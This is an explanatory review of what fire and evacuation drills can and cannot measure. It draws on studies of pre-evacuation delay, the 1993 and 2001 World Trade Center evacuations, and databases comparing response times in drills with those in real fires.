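# What fire and evacuation drills reveal, and fail to reveal, about real emergency response

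## What a drill is and what it can measure

A fire or evacuation drill is a planned rehearsal of an emergency response, without real danger. In a typical office drill, somebody sets off the alarm, the occupants walk down the stairs, and wardens (employees assigned to direct people and check that floors are empty) search the rooms. Everyone gathers at an assembly point, and a safety manager writes down how long the evacuation took. Organizations hold drills to improve the response (training) and to measure it (assessment). Many countries require drills by law. An Italian workplace with more than ten employees must hold one a year, while Canada's fire code calls for the supervisory staff of day-care centres to hold one every month.

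Drills also give researchers most of their data on how long people take to leave a building. The value of drills to safety managers and researchers depends on how closely behaviour in a drill resembles behaviour in a fire.

### The drill as a model

*Enhancing Egress Drills* (Gwynne, Boyce and colleagues, 2017) treats a drill as a model of an emergency, much as a computer simulation is. ("Egress" is the engineers' word for leaving a building.) A model is a simplified copy, and its usefulness depends on what it leaves out. A good drill keeps the people who would be there in a fire, the actual stairs and doors, and the procedure the staff would follow, but it leaves out the danger. Organizers cannot ethically fill a stairwell with smoke, and even crowding the stairs to create urgency could cause falls or a crush.

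A drill therefore most closely matches the physical conditions in the first minutes of a real fire, when most occupants have not encountered smoke or heat. Routine drills include little of what happens later, when conditions worsen, routes may become unusable and firefighters arrive.

Organizers also leave things out of drills to save money or avoid trouble. Italian rules advise against drills when a building is overcrowded or has elderly or infirm people in it, and New Zealand's exempt people with disabilities. Elsewhere, staff whose work cannot stop often stay at their desks. These omissions tend to make the drill easier than the event it represents. Gwynne and colleagues cite a study by Berlin and Carlström, who watched 19 joint exercises of emergency services. The scripts were so rigid that participants performed simple actions they already knew, had little chance to fail, and did not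 feel tested. Those were large exercises, but Gwynne and colleagues expect the same weakness in small building drills.

An airline can check how good a flight simulator is by comparing a pilot's performance in it with the same pilot's performance in the air, at least on routine flights. The owner of an office block can rarely check a fire drill this way, because the building hardly ever has a fire.

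### From the first cue to the assembly point

An evacuation begins with a cue, a sign that something is wrong, such as an alarm, smoke, a shaking floor, or a colleague's warning. In *The Process of Human Behavior in Fires*, Kuligowski (2009) drew on research into building fires and community disasters to describe how people respond. They perceive the cue, interpret the situation and the risk, decide what to do, and act. Each new piece of information restarts the process.

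An office worker who hears a bell might assume it is a test and keep typing. If a colleague mentions a smell of burning a minute later, the worker has two cues that agree, and may go into the corridor to ask what is happening. Researchers call this stage information seeking, or "milling" when people stand about and talk it over. If the answer is alarming, the worker may still save a file, fetch a coat and tell the next room before heading for the stairs and finally reaching a safe place.

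According to the research Kuligowski reviews, people are first inclined to think that nothing bad is happening and that they need not act. Several consistent cues, or information from an official source, make them more likely to conclude that there is a fire. Frequent false alarms (unplanned alarms when there is no danger) and a feeling of security in the building make them less likely to. In *Gaps in Human Behaviour in Fires Research*, Kinkel, van der Wal and colleagues (2025) describe similar behaviour from studies of real fires going back to 1956. In these fires, people ignore or misread cues, look for information, fight the fire and help others, and they do not panic.

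Engineers divide this sequence into two periods. Pre-evacuation time runs from the first alarm or other cue to a person's first deliberate movement towards safety. Travel time runs from that movement to arrival in a safe place. The office worker's trip into the corridor is part of pre-evacuation time, even though it involves walking.

Travel time is the easier of the two to predict. It depends mainly on distances, door widths, walking speeds and crowd density, which an engineer can either read off a plan or estimate. The ISO technical report *Fire-safety engineering* (2009) describes the methods for calculating travel and flow as relatively simple and robust. It also reports that the period before travel can often be the longest part of an escape. That period depends on what people believe, who they are with and what they were doing. Even people who share the belief that there is a fire may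 act differently. One may head for the exit, another may look for a friend and a third may fetch an extinguisher. Kuligowski found few studies that linked particular interpretations to particular decisions.

Drills physically reproduce the early minutes of an emergency best, but behaviour in those minutes also depends most on what people think is going on. An occupant who knows or guesses that the alarm is a drill skips working out what it means, which they would have to do in a real fire.

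### Available and required time

Fire engineers judge a building design by comparing two quantities. The available safe egress time, or ASET, is the time from ignition until conditions in a space would incapacitate the people there. The required safe egress time, or RSET, is the time from ignition until everyone can reach safety. ISO breaks the second into four parts:

RSET = detection time + warning time + pre-evacuation time + travel time

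The margin of safety is the difference:

margin = ASET − RSET

Detection time ends when a device or a person notices the fire, and warning time ends when the general alarm sounds. The last two terms are harder to apply to a crowd, because each person has a different pre-evacuation time and the spread of those times determines whether queues form. Suppose 300 people are in a hall, each needs 20 seconds to walk to the doors, and the doors let through two people a second. If all 300 start walking 30 seconds after the alarm, a queue forms and the last person leaves at about 200 seconds. If they start at evenly spaced moments over ten minutes, no queue forms and the last person leaves at about 620 seconds. Wider doors would shorten the evacuation only in the first case.

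A drill covers only part of this comparison. Because somebody sets off the alarm on purpose, the drill normally doesn't show how long a fire would burn before anyone noticed it. It also can't provide the ASET, which engineers calculate from the growth of the fire and the spread of heat, smoke and toxic gas. Knowing that a building empties in six minutes is therefore not enough to tell whether it is safe, since a fire might leave people ten minutes to escape or only four.

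A drill can supply pre-evacuation and travel times, and any error in the pre-evacuation times directly affects the calculated safety margin. If people leave sooner in drills than they would in a fire, an engineer who relies on drill figures will think the building safer than it is. Averill, Reneke and Peacock, in *Required Safe Egress Time*, recommend that future data collection focus on emergency evacuations instead of fire drills. Better data would still leave a gap in theory. Kuligowski, Gwynne and colleagues attribute the poor treatment of human behaviour in RSET estimates mainly to the lack of a comprehensive model of how evacuees make decisions.

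### Training and assessment

Gwynne, Amos and colleagues (2020) argue in *The Future of Evacuation Drills* that a drill can either teach occupants or test them, and that doing both takes considerable extra effort and resources, which organizations often lack or do not apply. Yet safety managers often expect one drill to do both. The review grew out of a British and Canadian project that held workshops with 30 experts from five countries.

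The conflict between teaching and measurement comes from what staff do during the drill. A warden who redirects people heading for the wrong stairs teaches them the right route. But if that warden would not be there in a fire, the help makes the evacuation unrealistically fast. A warden who stays silent avoids this distortion but lets people practise a mistake. The 2017 review by Gwynne and colleagues suggests not intervening during the drill and teaching afterwards in a detailed debriefing. Few organizations do this, which requires observers or cameras to record what individuals did and staff time to analyse and present the record.

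How much people learn from drills is also uncertain. The 2020 review by Gwynne and colleagues found limited evidence of lasting training benefits. Part of the reason, according to the earlier review, is that researchers have used drills for decades to time evacuees but have seldom studied the effect of the drills themselves. Very little research shows how one drill affects later performance, how much a second adds, or how often to hold them. This lack of studies does not prove that drills fail to teach. Kuligowski's survey links knowledge of fire and training to a greater likelihood that people notice cues and recognize a fire, though this finding covers training of every kind, not only drills.

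The 2017 review outlines a drill programme for an office building with 5,000 occupants. Instead of four full evacuations a year, the owner would hold one and add guided walks along the exit routes, small-group practice, individual tests, table-top exercises for staff, computer simulation, virtual reality sessions and debriefings. Gwynne and colleagues estimate that this would take 35,500 person-hours a year, against 40,000 for the four evacuations. The saving depends on counting two hours per person for each conventional drill but one hour for the single drill in the new programme, where debriefing is counted separately. At one hour each, four drills would take only 20,000 person-hours. The stronger argument for the programme is that it separates teaching from testing and covers individual skills that a mass evacuation barely exercises, although nobody has yet measured how much each component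 improves performance.

### The levels a drill can test

"The drill went well" can mean very different things. The two reviews distinguish the levels below, from a single act to an incident involving several sites.

| Level | Example of a question at that level |
|---|---|
| One act | Can this warden operate a fire extinguisher? |
| One role | Can a warden carry out all the duties of the post? |
| One group | Do the people assigned to sweep a floor search all of it? |
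| Several groups | Do wardens and security staff work together? |
| One procedure | Does an evacuation in phases run as planned? |
| Several procedures | Do security measures obstruct the evacuation? |
| Whole building | How long do all the occupants take to reach relative safety? |
| Outside agencies | Do fire and ambulance crews coordinate? |
| Several buildings | Can a shared assembly point cope with everyone who arrives? |

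A result at one level is poor evidence about another. If the top floor happens to be empty on the day of a drill, the building can empty within its time limit even though the wardens never searched that floor, and nobody could detect the missed search from the total time. Likewise, every warden may pass an individual test, and the stairs may still jam when people from several floors meet on them.

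The most common measure of a drill is the final evacuation time. The experts at the workshops behind the 2020 review objected that this treats the drill as a "black box", recording the outcome but not how it came about. People may reach the assembly point in time without having followed the procedure, and the organization then wrongly credits its plan with the success. The British standard BS 9999 calls for results at various levels of operation as well as the final outcome.

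Even a careful record describes only one occasion. Gwynne and colleagues compare a drill to a single data point from the range of outcomes that the same scenario could produce with slightly different starting conditions. A manager with a few drills a year must choose between repeating one scenario, to learn how much the result varies, and trying several scenarios once each. Occupants also learn from each drill, so a repeated drill tests people with more experience than they had the first time.

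### Why real emergencies are poorly measured

Comparing drills with fires would test all this, but good records of fires are scarce. In *A Pre-Evacuation Database for Use in Egress Simulations*, Lovreglio, Kuligowski and colleagues assembled pre-evacuation times for 13,591 people in 16 countries. They found usable data from 103 drills and only 9 fires. An earlier collection they built on had 72 drills and 4 fires. Collecting data by waiting for emergencies is also slow. *Data collection and analysis of evacuation situations* (Rinne, Tillander and Grönberg, 2010) covered 18 events in Finland, of which 12 were ordinary drills and 4 were real fire alarms.

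Drill organizers can put observers and cameras in place beforehand. Nobody does this for a real fire, and most footage of fires is accidental. For *Evacuation behaviors and emergency communications*, van der Wal, Robinson and colleagues (2021) gathered 126 videos of 107 real incidents from a disaster archive and YouTube. Visitors, evacuees and other bystanders had shot 83% of them, and only 5% came from security cameras or webcams. Just 78 showed the beginning of the incident, which researchers need in order to measure accurately how long people took to respond. Such a collection also favours events that somebody thought worth filming, and people who stop to film delay their own escape. Detailed footage from fixed surroundings is so unusual that Philpot and Levine (2022), in *Evacuation Behavior in a Subway Train Emergency*, could present the first close video analysis of passengers during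 an explosion and fire on a subway train, covering 40 people in one carriage.

For most emergencies, researchers have to rely on survivors' accounts. Interviews and questionnaires can reveal what people thought a cue meant, which video can't show. But survivors may misremember the order and length of events, and researchers can't interview people who delayed too long and died.

Developers often build and calibrate evacuation software with data from drills, as Gwynne and colleagues point out in their 2020 review. The software can therefore reproduce whatever is unrealistic about the drills, so agreement between a drill and a simulation of the same building is weak evidence that either resembles a fire.

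## The World Trade Center, from the 1993 bombing to the 2001 evacuation

The World Trade Center in New York is an exception to this shortage of records. People fled its two 110-storey towers in February 1993 and again in September 2001, and researchers surveyed survivors of both evacuations. The fullest account of the 2001 evacuation comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that investigated the disaster. Its report, *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications* (Averill, Mileti and colleagues, 2005), draws on more than 1,000 interviews with survivors, recordings of emergency calls, building plans and the towers' safety manuals. It also describes the drills tenants took part in before the attacks.

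### The 1993 bombing

At 12:18 p.m. on 26 February 1993 a bomb of at least 450 kilograms exploded in the garage beneath the complex and killed six people. Smoke rose through the lift shafts and stairwells, and within about a minute people on the 44th floor of the north tower could see only 30 centimetres ahead. The explosion also disabled the emergency communication system, so some 50,000 people in the two towers had no alarm and no announcements to tell them whether to stay or go. Within an hour and a quarter the stairwell lights failed. People on the upper floors took one and a half to three hours to get out.

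Guylène Proulx and Rita Fahy surveyed the evacuees and found that those sampled from one tower waited a mean of 11.3 minutes before leaving, and those from the other 28.4 minutes. A few people who waited for hours raise such means. Gershon, Magda and colleagues (2011), in *The World Trade Center evacuation study*, note that the median delays in 1993 and 2001 were similar, although some people in the north tower in 1993 waited as long as four hours. They also repeat a report that firefighters found workers still at their desks six hours after the first order to leave, but the office floors were empty after about four hours, according to NIST.

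Among the 2001 survivors who had been through the 1993 bombing, 30% of those in the north tower told NIST they had waited before leaving in 1993, compared with 69% of those in the south tower. The bomb affected the north tower more, and the stronger cues there probably explain part of the gap.

The Port Authority of New York and New Jersey, which owned the complex, then spent $250 million on repairs and safety improvements. It put luminous paint on stair treads and handrails, gave the stairwell lights several independent power supplies, and installed a new alarm system with duplicate controls and command stations in the lobbies. Floor wardens received torches, whistles, hats and special training. The Port Authority also began holding joint drills with the Fire Department.

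### What the drills rehearsed

Port Authority policy required a drill every six months. Floor wardens told tenants about each drill three days ahead, and a loudspeaker message announced when it was about to begin. Attendance was compulsory, except for a skeleton staff, who had to attend the next one.

When the alarm sounded, people left their desks and gathered in the central corridor near a stairwell. The wardens pointed out the stairs, told people not to fight fires or use the lifts, and gave them a telephone number to call if there was a problem. They also told people to obey the deputy fire safety director, who made announcements from the lobby. They explained phased evacuation, in which people on the fire floor and the floors around it walk down to three floors below the fire while everyone else stays put.

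Most drills did not take people into the stairwells. A 1973 New York law barred building managers and employers from requiring anyone to enter a stairwell during a drill. Averill and colleagues think the rule may reflect worries about liability and lost working time. In their telephone survey, 66% of survivors recalled at least one drill in the year before the attacks. Of those, 93% had learned where the nearest stairwell was, but 82% had not entered it during a drill. Among all survivors, 51% had never used a World Trade Center stairwell. Gershon and colleagues found a similar pattern in a separate survey of 1,444 evacuees. Although 80% had taken part in a drill in their building, only 10% had ever entered a stairwell during one and only 6% had ever left the building.

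The drills and the prepared announcements taught people to wait. The script for a fire included "Please wait until we announce your floor number over the public address system." This had a practical reason, since each tower had only three stairwells and sending everybody into them for a small fire would have slowed the few who needed to leave. In NIST's simulations, a phased evacuation took 4 to 11 minutes, while evacuating a fully occupied tower took 92 to 112 minutes or more.

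About 70% of people told NIST that they knew the procedure, but they described it differently. Some said to wait in the corridor, others to meet outside for a head count, and others to go down a certain number of flights. Half of Gershon's respondents did not feel confident about leaving without directions from fire or security staff.

The drills also covered only one kind of emergency. During a bomb threat in 1977, a restaurant employee from the north tower told a reporter that they were on a team trained for fire drills but had no idea what to do about a bomb. By 2001 the emergency manual included chapters on bomb threats, floods, gas leaks and power failures, but it did not specifically address an aircraft hitting the building.

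### The north tower

At 8:46:30 a.m. on 11 September 2001, hijackers flew an airliner into floors 93 to 99 of the north tower. The impact destroyed all three stairwells and the lifts in that part of the building, so people above the 91st floor had no way down, however well they had been drilled. All of the roughly 1,355 people there died.

The drills taught people in the towers to go down but did not explicitly tell them not to go up. Of Gershon's respondents, 26% thought they could escape by the roof in an emergency, and another 25% were unsure. A person climbing the stairs would have met a locked door at the 110th floor and two more beyond it, the last of which only a control room could open. Police considered a helicopter rescue on September 11 but ruled it out because of the heat and smoke, so open doors would probably have saved nobody. An explicit instruction in the drills would still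 have corrected the belief that the roof was a way out.

Everyone below the impact knew at once that something had happened. Most felt the building sway, and many heard a crash, but they did not know what it was or whether to leave. In a drill, they would have walked to the corridor and listened for instructions from the lobby. The deputy fire safety director first asked people over the announcement system to stand by while staff investigated an alarm, and within about ten minutes told them to leave by the stairs. Few if any people heard these announcements, probably because the crash had wrecked communications equipment on the 22nd floor.

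The habit of waiting for instructions now delayed some people. A survivor from a floor in the 60s recalled a secretary asking, "Aren't we supposed to wait for an announcement?" Others telephoned for advice. The Port Authority police desk generally told callers to leave, while the city's 911 operators generally told them to stay and await rescue, as their protocols required. The drills had given people a number to call but had not prepared anyone for contradictory answers.

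Even so, most people left quickly. Half of the survivors from below the 77th floor had left their own floor within 3 minutes, and half of those from floors 77 to 91 had done so within 5. Before leaving, they talked to colleagues, collected belongings and looked for one another. One person on a floor in the 60s went back to the fax machine because some documents had failed to send. An announced drill gives little practice in abandoning such tasks, because people with three days' notice can finish their calls and faxes beforehand.

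### The south tower

People in the south tower had sixteen minutes between the crash into the north tower and the crash into their own. Some had seen the fireball through a window, and others had heard a bang or learned the news from a colleague. They had to decide whether a fire in the other tower was a reason to leave theirs, a decision no drill had covered. Most decided to leave. When the second aircraft struck at 9:02:59, around nine in ten of the eventual survivors had started to leave and 41% were already outside.

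The figures below come from NIST's telephone survey, which covered 440 survivors of the north tower and 363 of the south.

| | North tower | South tower |
|---|---|---|
| First noticed the building move or shake | 63% | 11% |
| First heard a crash or explosion | 30% | 51% |
| Felt at first that their own life was at risk | 41% | 29% |
| Talked to others before leaving | 70% | 75% |
| Gathered belongings | 46% | 57% |
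| Searched for others | 23% | 32% |
| Continued working | 3% | 6% |
| Mean delay, lower floors | 5.7 min | 6.3 min |
| Mean delay, middle floors | 4.8 min | 7.1 min |
| Mean delay, upper floors | 7.4 min | 4.2 min |
| Mean time to get out of the building | 41.9 min | 25.0 min |

The delay on the south tower's upper floors looks short partly because most of the people who were slow to leave died and could not be surveyed. The second aircraft hit floors 78 to 84, and NIST could identify only 18 people who were at or above the impact and got out afterwards.

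At about 9:00, lobby staff made their first announcement to the whole south tower. They said that there was a fire in the north tower, that the south tower was secure, and that people should return to their offices, according to Averill and colleagues' reconstruction from interviews. A second announcement two minutes later, which survives on an answering-machine recording, said that people "may wish to start an orderly evacuation" if conditions on their floor warranted it.

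The drills had taught people to obey announcements, and some obeyed this one. A person from a floor in the 30s left the stairs, took a lift back up and was on the telephone saying that all was well when the aircraft hit. Others relied on what they had seen, or on someone nearby. One fire warden told people to ignore the message and leave. An evacuee, afraid that people turning back would block the stairs, shouted at them to keep going down and deliberately misled them about the message.

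Gershon and colleagues found that people in the south tower who heard an announcement had 1.51 times the odds of a long delay before leaving (95% confidence interval 1.07 to 2.14). If the chance of a long delay were otherwise 50%, that ratio would make it about 60%. The announcement may well have held people back, but the figure overstates the evidence for this because people who left promptly were less likely to hear it. On average, people left about six minutes after the first crash, and the announcement came more than thirteen minutes after it.

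The drills taught people not to use the lifts, but about one in six survivors of the south tower did. The lifts there still worked before the second impact, and Averill and colleagues conclude that using them significantly reduced the death toll. But people had to wait for the lifts, and many of those killed by the second aircraft were standing in the lift lobby on the 78th floor. In the north tower, the first impact had put the lifts out of action, and some had fallen down their shafts.

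### On the stairs

More than half of the survivors had never been inside the stairwells, which were confusing. At several levels a stairwell changed position, and people had to walk along a horizontal corridor, sometimes more than 30 metres long, to find where it continued. In conference slides that share the main report's title, *Occupant Behavior, Egress, and Emergency Communications*, Averill (2005) describes groups that stopped at these corridors and debated what to do. In Gershon's survey, 26% had difficulty following the stairwell route. Drills stopped at the stairwell door, so they did not cover the corridors, as a single walk down would have.

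The length of the descent also surprised people. Many interviewees in Gershon's study did not know how far they were from safety because they had never timed the walk. Many evacuees had to rest on the way down, and 8% of Gershon's respondents said their shoes slowed them.

In the north tower the median survivor descended 1.2 floors a minute, or about 0.2 metres a second along the stairs, near the slow end of published speeds. At that rate a person on the 60th floor needed 50 minutes to get down. Before the south tower collapsed, about 1.5 people a second left the three stairwells combined, half the rate given by an engineer's rule of thumb. Crowding, water from sprinklers, injured people coming down and firefighters going up all slowed the flow. A full evacuation drill could have measured an orderly descent on clear stairs and shown each tenant roughly how long it took, but it could not have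 reproduced the water or the firefighters.

The equipment installed after 1993 did help. In the telephone survey, 18% of north-tower survivors said the luminous paint helped them, and some used it to find their way when the south tower's collapse filled the stairs with dust and put out the lights.

### What predicted delay

To find out why some people left later than others, Averill and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the telephone interviews from each tower. Delay meant pre-evacuation time, counted from when a person first noticed that something was wrong. Six variables predicted it:

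delay = a + b₁(cues) + b₂(floor) + b₃(information received) + b₄(perceived risk) + b₅(information sought) + b₆(preparations)

Here the cues are physical signs only, and preparations are tasks such as telephoning or packing a bag. Each b is the effect of one variable on delay with the other five held constant. Three more equations, for perceived risk, information sought and preparations, allow a variable to affect delay indirectly, through another variable. The size of an indirect effect is the product of the coefficients along its path. For example, seeing more smoke might raise information seeking by 0.4 units, each unit of information seeking might add 0.5 units of preparations, and each unit of preparations might add 2 minutes of delay. The smoke would then add 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.4 minutes by that route.

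The models accounted for 49% of the variation in delay in the north tower and 56% in the south, which is high for research on evacuation. In both towers preparations had the strongest direct effect, which is almost true by definition because time spent preparing to leave is part of the delay. The causes of those preparations are more informative. In the north tower, people who saw smoke or damage, or who were on high floors, looked for more information, then made preparations, and so left later. In the south tower, perceived risk was also a step in this sequence.

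With everything else held constant, people on higher floors left sooner. But they also saw more damage and did more before leaving, which delayed them. This delay is one likely reason why average delays in the north tower were longest near the impact.

Kuligowski and Mileti (2009), in *Modeling Pre-Evacuation Delay by Occupants in World Trade Center Towers*, reanalysed the telephone data with the same kind of model, path analysis. They concluded that theories about how communities respond to disasters also hold for building fires. Delays were longer among occupants who encountered more cues, were on lower floors, sought and received more information, made more preparations and perceived greater risk. Because both researchers had worked on the NIST study and used the same data, the agreement between the two analyses is not an independent replication.

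Gershon and colleagues found the opposite for perceived risk. In their survey, people who at first judged the situation serious had 3.78 times the odds of leaving quickly (95% interval 2.93 to 4.88). Both results can be true of the same evacuation, and they probably differ because the studies measured different things. Gershon's "serious" category covered people who thought the event was serious and that they would have to evacuate immediately, so it includes the decision to go. In the path model, risk is a feeling of danger, which can also lead people to find out more, warn a colleague or ring home.

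### Whether drills led people to leave sooner

Neither NIST's six predictors nor those that Kuligowski and Mileti report include drills or training. These models therefore cannot show whether people who had taken part in drills left earlier than others on the same floor who saw the same cues and felt in equal danger.

One scale in Gershon's study scored each person's preparedness on ten items, including whether they had taken part in drills, had evacuated the building before, and knew such things as the number of stairwells. The mean score was only 3.26. The scores did not predict how soon people left or how long they took to get out.

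A second scale had eight items about the employer, such as whether someone was responsible for clearing the floor, whether staff had received written instructions, whether there was a plan for a head count, and whether managers and colleagues took part in drills. This scale did predict earlier departure. Compared with people who gave extremely low scores, those with higher scores had 3.25 times the odds of starting quickly in the north tower (95% interval 1.08 to 9.75) and 2.36 times in the south (1.06 to 5.28). Only the north-tower figure is adjusted for emergency-service experience, Port Authority employment and membership of a fire safety team.

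These intervals only narrowly rule out no effect, and Gershon and colleagues tested many other associations. The scale also combines drills with other things an organized employer does. The results support the idea that people leave sooner when their managers take evacuation seriously, but they don't show how much the drills contributed.

The people with the most training tended to leave later. Members of fire safety teams had 1.67 times the odds of a delayed start, and people with experience in the military, emergency services or security had 1.76 times. Gershon and colleagues think the team members were probably taking charge of others. In an example from a NIST interview, a fire warden in the south tower had gone down several floors before remembering the job. The warden took a lift back up, checked the floor for stragglers, called security as the training required, and was still there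 when the aircraft hit. Departure time is therefore a poor measure of what the training achieved, because a warden who leaves early may be neglecting a duty.

Face-to-face interviews suggest a less direct role for training. In *Model Building*, Kuligowski analysed 245 interviews from Project HEED and found that training, earlier experience and social roles all influenced how people interpreted what they saw and heard. The same experience could lead people to opposite conclusions. Two survivors from floors in the 70s of the north tower told NIST what they had learned from living through the 1993 bombing. One had decided that there was no point in staying and left as fast as possible, while the other waited for instructions over the loudspeakers.

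The surveys offer no good evidence that drills made people leave sooner, but they were also poorly suited to detecting such an effect because most people had been through much the same drill. In that drill, people practiced gathering in a corridor and waiting for orders. In the north tower, where no audible orders came, someone who followed the drill would have started down the stairs later than someone who had never attended one.

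Survivors were divided on whether their training had helped. About 66% of north tower survivors with drill training and 60% of those in the south tower told NIST that it had been somewhat or very helpful on the day. In Gershon's survey, 60% did not believe their fire safety training had prepared them to evacuate.

### Survivors, memory and part-empty towers

These surveys include only survivors, which matters most in the upper part of the south tower. Averill and colleagues warn that this biases their estimate of how floor affects delay there, a coefficient of −0.19, and that the true value is probably closer to zero. The same bias would distort any comparison of drilled and undrilled people on those floors. For example, if people who had learned in drills to wait for instructions died in greater numbers, the surveys would miss the drills' worst effect.

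The times also come from memory. Gershon's respondents filled in their questionnaires about two years after the attacks, with a printed timeline of the morning to help them. NIST asked south-tower survivors how many minutes they had waited before leaving and, separately, whether they had left before the second impact. Based on the reported minutes, 86% had left before the impact, but 91% said they had when asked directly. The difference is within the survey's margin of error, but it is large compared with some of the effects at issue. Memories of drills may be no better, since 17% could not say whether they had attended one in the previous year.

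Gershon's sample had another weakness. The team first selected people at random from a list of security badges, but then added volunteers from a city health registry and the study's website. The sample's average delays still agree closely with NIST's.

The low number of deaths below the impact floors is also weak evidence that the drills worked. About 7,500 people escaped from the north tower, while 107 who had been below the impact died. NIST counted 11 such deaths in the south tower. But only about 17,400 people were in the two towers at 8:46, though each could have held 19,800, not counting visitors. Averill and colleagues estimate that if both had been full, about 14,000 people would not have got out in time. With the same drills and behaviour, far more people would have died, many of them on the stairs.

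Comparing 2001 with 1993 also leaves the contribution of the drills unknown. People got out much faster in 2001, and Gershon and colleagues credit the better stairwells and the training of the fire safety teams. But in 1993 there were almost three times as many people in the towers, smoke filled the stairs and the lights went out. The luminous paint and the backup lighting plausibly explain some of the improvement.

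### Rick Rescorla and Morgan Stanley

The best-known argument for the drills rests on one firm, Morgan Stanley, an investment bank with offices on floors from the 40s to the 70s of the south tower. According to newspapers and books, its head of security, Rick Rescorla, expected another attack after 1993 and made the staff practise walking down the stairs, though busy bankers objected. On 11 September he ignored the advice to stay, used a bullhorn to order everyone out and went back up to look for stragglers. He died in the collapse. Almost all of the roughly 2,700 Morgan Stanley employees in the tower survived.

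If the drills took that form, they went well beyond the Port Authority's, which usually stopped at the stairwell door. The story shows that a large firm in a skyscraper could rehearse the descent and that its people could then carry it out, but it is much weaker evidence that the rehearsals saved them.

All of Morgan Stanley's floors in the tower were below the impact, where nearly everyone survived. NIST found that 11 people who had started below the 78th floor died, out of several thousand who worked for many employers. A firm that had never held a drill could also have expected to lose very few staff on those floors. Leaving early was common too, since around nine in ten of the tower's survivors had started to leave before the second aircraft struck.

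An early start mattered for people high in the building. At the north tower's median pace, someone on the 74th floor needed about 62 minutes to get down, and the south tower stood for only 56 minutes after the second impact, at 9:03. People in the south tower generally moved faster, at about 30 seconds a floor by Gershon's estimate, which would cut the descent to 37 minutes. Even so, at the rate NIST measured in the north tower, 2,700 people would have filled all of the south tower's stairs for half an hour. If they had stayed at their desks until the second impact, the stairs would have been more crowded for everyone. Getting them out early probably helped a good deal, whatever made them leave.

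It is harder to establish whether the drills made them leave. A recording from that morning complicates the story that they defied orders. At 8:49, eleven minutes before the announcement that sent people back to their offices, an unnamed caller from Morgan Stanley asked the Port Authority police desk whether there was an order to evacuate the south tower. The officer replied that everybody should get out. So within three minutes of the first crash, at least one person at the firm had official advice to leave.

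A fair test would compare the departure times of Morgan Stanley's staff with those of tenants on nearby floors who had seen and heard the same things. Even a clear difference could be due to the staff having practised the descent or to Rescorla telling them through a bullhorn to go.

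## Delay times in drills and in fires

Drills at the World Trade Center usually stopped at the stairwell door, so they produced no departure times to compare with those of 11 September. Comparing drills with fires requires delay times from many buildings. The pre-evacuation database that Lovreglio and colleagues published in 2019, the largest collection at the time, covers 103 drills and 9 fires. It labels 93 of the drills as unannounced. For each event, it lists the mean delay, the standard deviation (how widely people's times spread around the mean), the type of alarm and the number of people timed.

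For shops, schools and theatres it has drills but no fires. Offices, hotels and apartment buildings have both, with these mean delays in minutes:

| Building | Drills | Fires |
|---|---|---|
| Offices | 0.5 to 2.7 (ten drills) | 5.4 (Australia, no alarm) |
| Hotels | 1.5 to 2.3 (three drills) | 21.1 and 73.6 (United States, no alarm) |
| Apartments, no alarm fault noted | 1.5 to 3.3 (four drills) | 10.7 (Australia, early morning) |
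| Apartments, alarm performed poorly | 8.3 and 10.2 (two drills) | 13.2 (Canada, early morning) |

The office row leaves out the 1993 World Trade Center bombing, where mean delays in the two towers were even longer and there was also no alarm.

In the first two rows, the mean delay in a fire is between 2 and 50 times the mean in a drill. The fires in the table differ from the drills in much more than danger, so these figures don't show that danger itself makes people respond more slowly. The three hotel drills each used a single corridor, and a telephone message alerted the guests. The two hotel fires were in buildings of 13 and 26 storeys where no alarm sounded.

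The comparison also rests on six events, fewer than the total of nine fires. The tables in the database label only seven sets of times as fires, and two of those come from the same event, the 1993 bombing, one for each tower.

### The alarm and the hour

The apartment buildings offer the best chance to separate the effect of the alarm from the effect of danger, because some drills there had bad alarms. For *Time Delay to Start Evacuating Upon Hearing a Fire Alarm*, Proulx (1994) filmed drills in four Canadian apartment buildings of about 100 apartments each. Residents had received a memo saying a drill would take place in the coming week. Most of those who heard the alarm started to leave about two and a half minutes after it began, but individual times ranged from 30 seconds to more than 24 minutes.

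These appear to be the four mid-rise drills that the database takes from a 1994 Canadian report, although the database lists them as unannounced. The mean delays were 2.7 and 3.3 minutes in two of the buildings, and 8.3 and 10.2 minutes in the other two, where the alarm performed poorly. That is roughly three times as long, even though all four buildings were of similar height and nobody was in danger. With only two buildings in each group, some of the difference could be due to who lived there. The most likely explanation, though, is that residents who couldn't hear the alarm had no reason to leave until something else happened, such as a neighbour knocking. Delay was measured from the start of the alarm, so it includes that wait.

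The Canadian fire in the table, at a 30-storey tower in North York, Ontario, in January 1995, combined a poor alarm with an early-morning start. The mean delay was 13.2 minutes. Weighted by the number of people timed, the average was 2.3 minutes in the four Canadian drills with no alarm fault and 9.4 minutes in the two with poor alarms. By this rough estimate, the poor alarm might explain 7.1 minutes, or about two-thirds, of the 10.9-minute gap between an ordinary drill and the fire. The remaining 3.8 minutes could reflect the early hour, the height of the tower, errors of memory and the danger itself, but there is no way to separate their effects.

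The Australian apartment fire does not fit that explanation, since the database notes no alarm fault there and the mean was still 10.7 minutes. This fire also started early in the morning, when most residents would have had to wake up and dress. In the Australian office fire, workers without an alarm took about half as long to leave as the apartment residents, who had one. *Timing Human Response In Real Fires* (Brennan, 1997) calculates both sets of times in the same way. The hour probably explains much of the difference, but apartment residents are also behind separate front doors, may have children to collect, and have no wardens to hurry them along.

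None of the apartment drills is recorded as taking place in the early morning, so the database cannot show how long residents would take to respond to a drill at that hour. An organizer could find out by holding a drill at five in the morning, though this would annoy some residents.

Lovreglio and colleagues also ran a cluster analysis, which sorts events into groups with similar means and standard deviations. It separated only four of the 112 events from the rest. All four were fires in tall offices or hotels, and none had an alarm. The three other fires fell into the same group as the drills. The researchers warn against inferring causes from the groups, because the original studies left out many details that might matter. In *The Time Delay To Start Evacuation*, Proulx and Fahy (1997) also paid particular attention to problems in alerting occupants. They reviewed apartment and office drills,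 a Canadian apartment fire that killed six people, and the 1993 bombing.

If missing or inaudible alarms cause most of the gap between delay times in drills and in fires, people may respond to an alarm they can hear about as fast in a fire as in a drill. But alarms do fail in fires, and a drill that starts with a working alarm doesn't show how long people take to respond without one.

### A fire with a working alarm

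Every office drill in the database had an alarm, so the office figures can't be sorted in the same way. The closest available comparison is with a 2008 office fire in which the alarm worked. It broke out late on a winter afternoon in the outer wall of a 32-storey building in the United States. Kuligowski and Hoskins (2010), in *Occupant Behavior in a High-rise Office Building Fire*, analysed questionnaires from 375 of the people inside. These occupants reported an average delay of 10.4 minutes, nearly four times the mean of the slowest office drill in the database. Individual answers ranged from 1 to 45 minutes.

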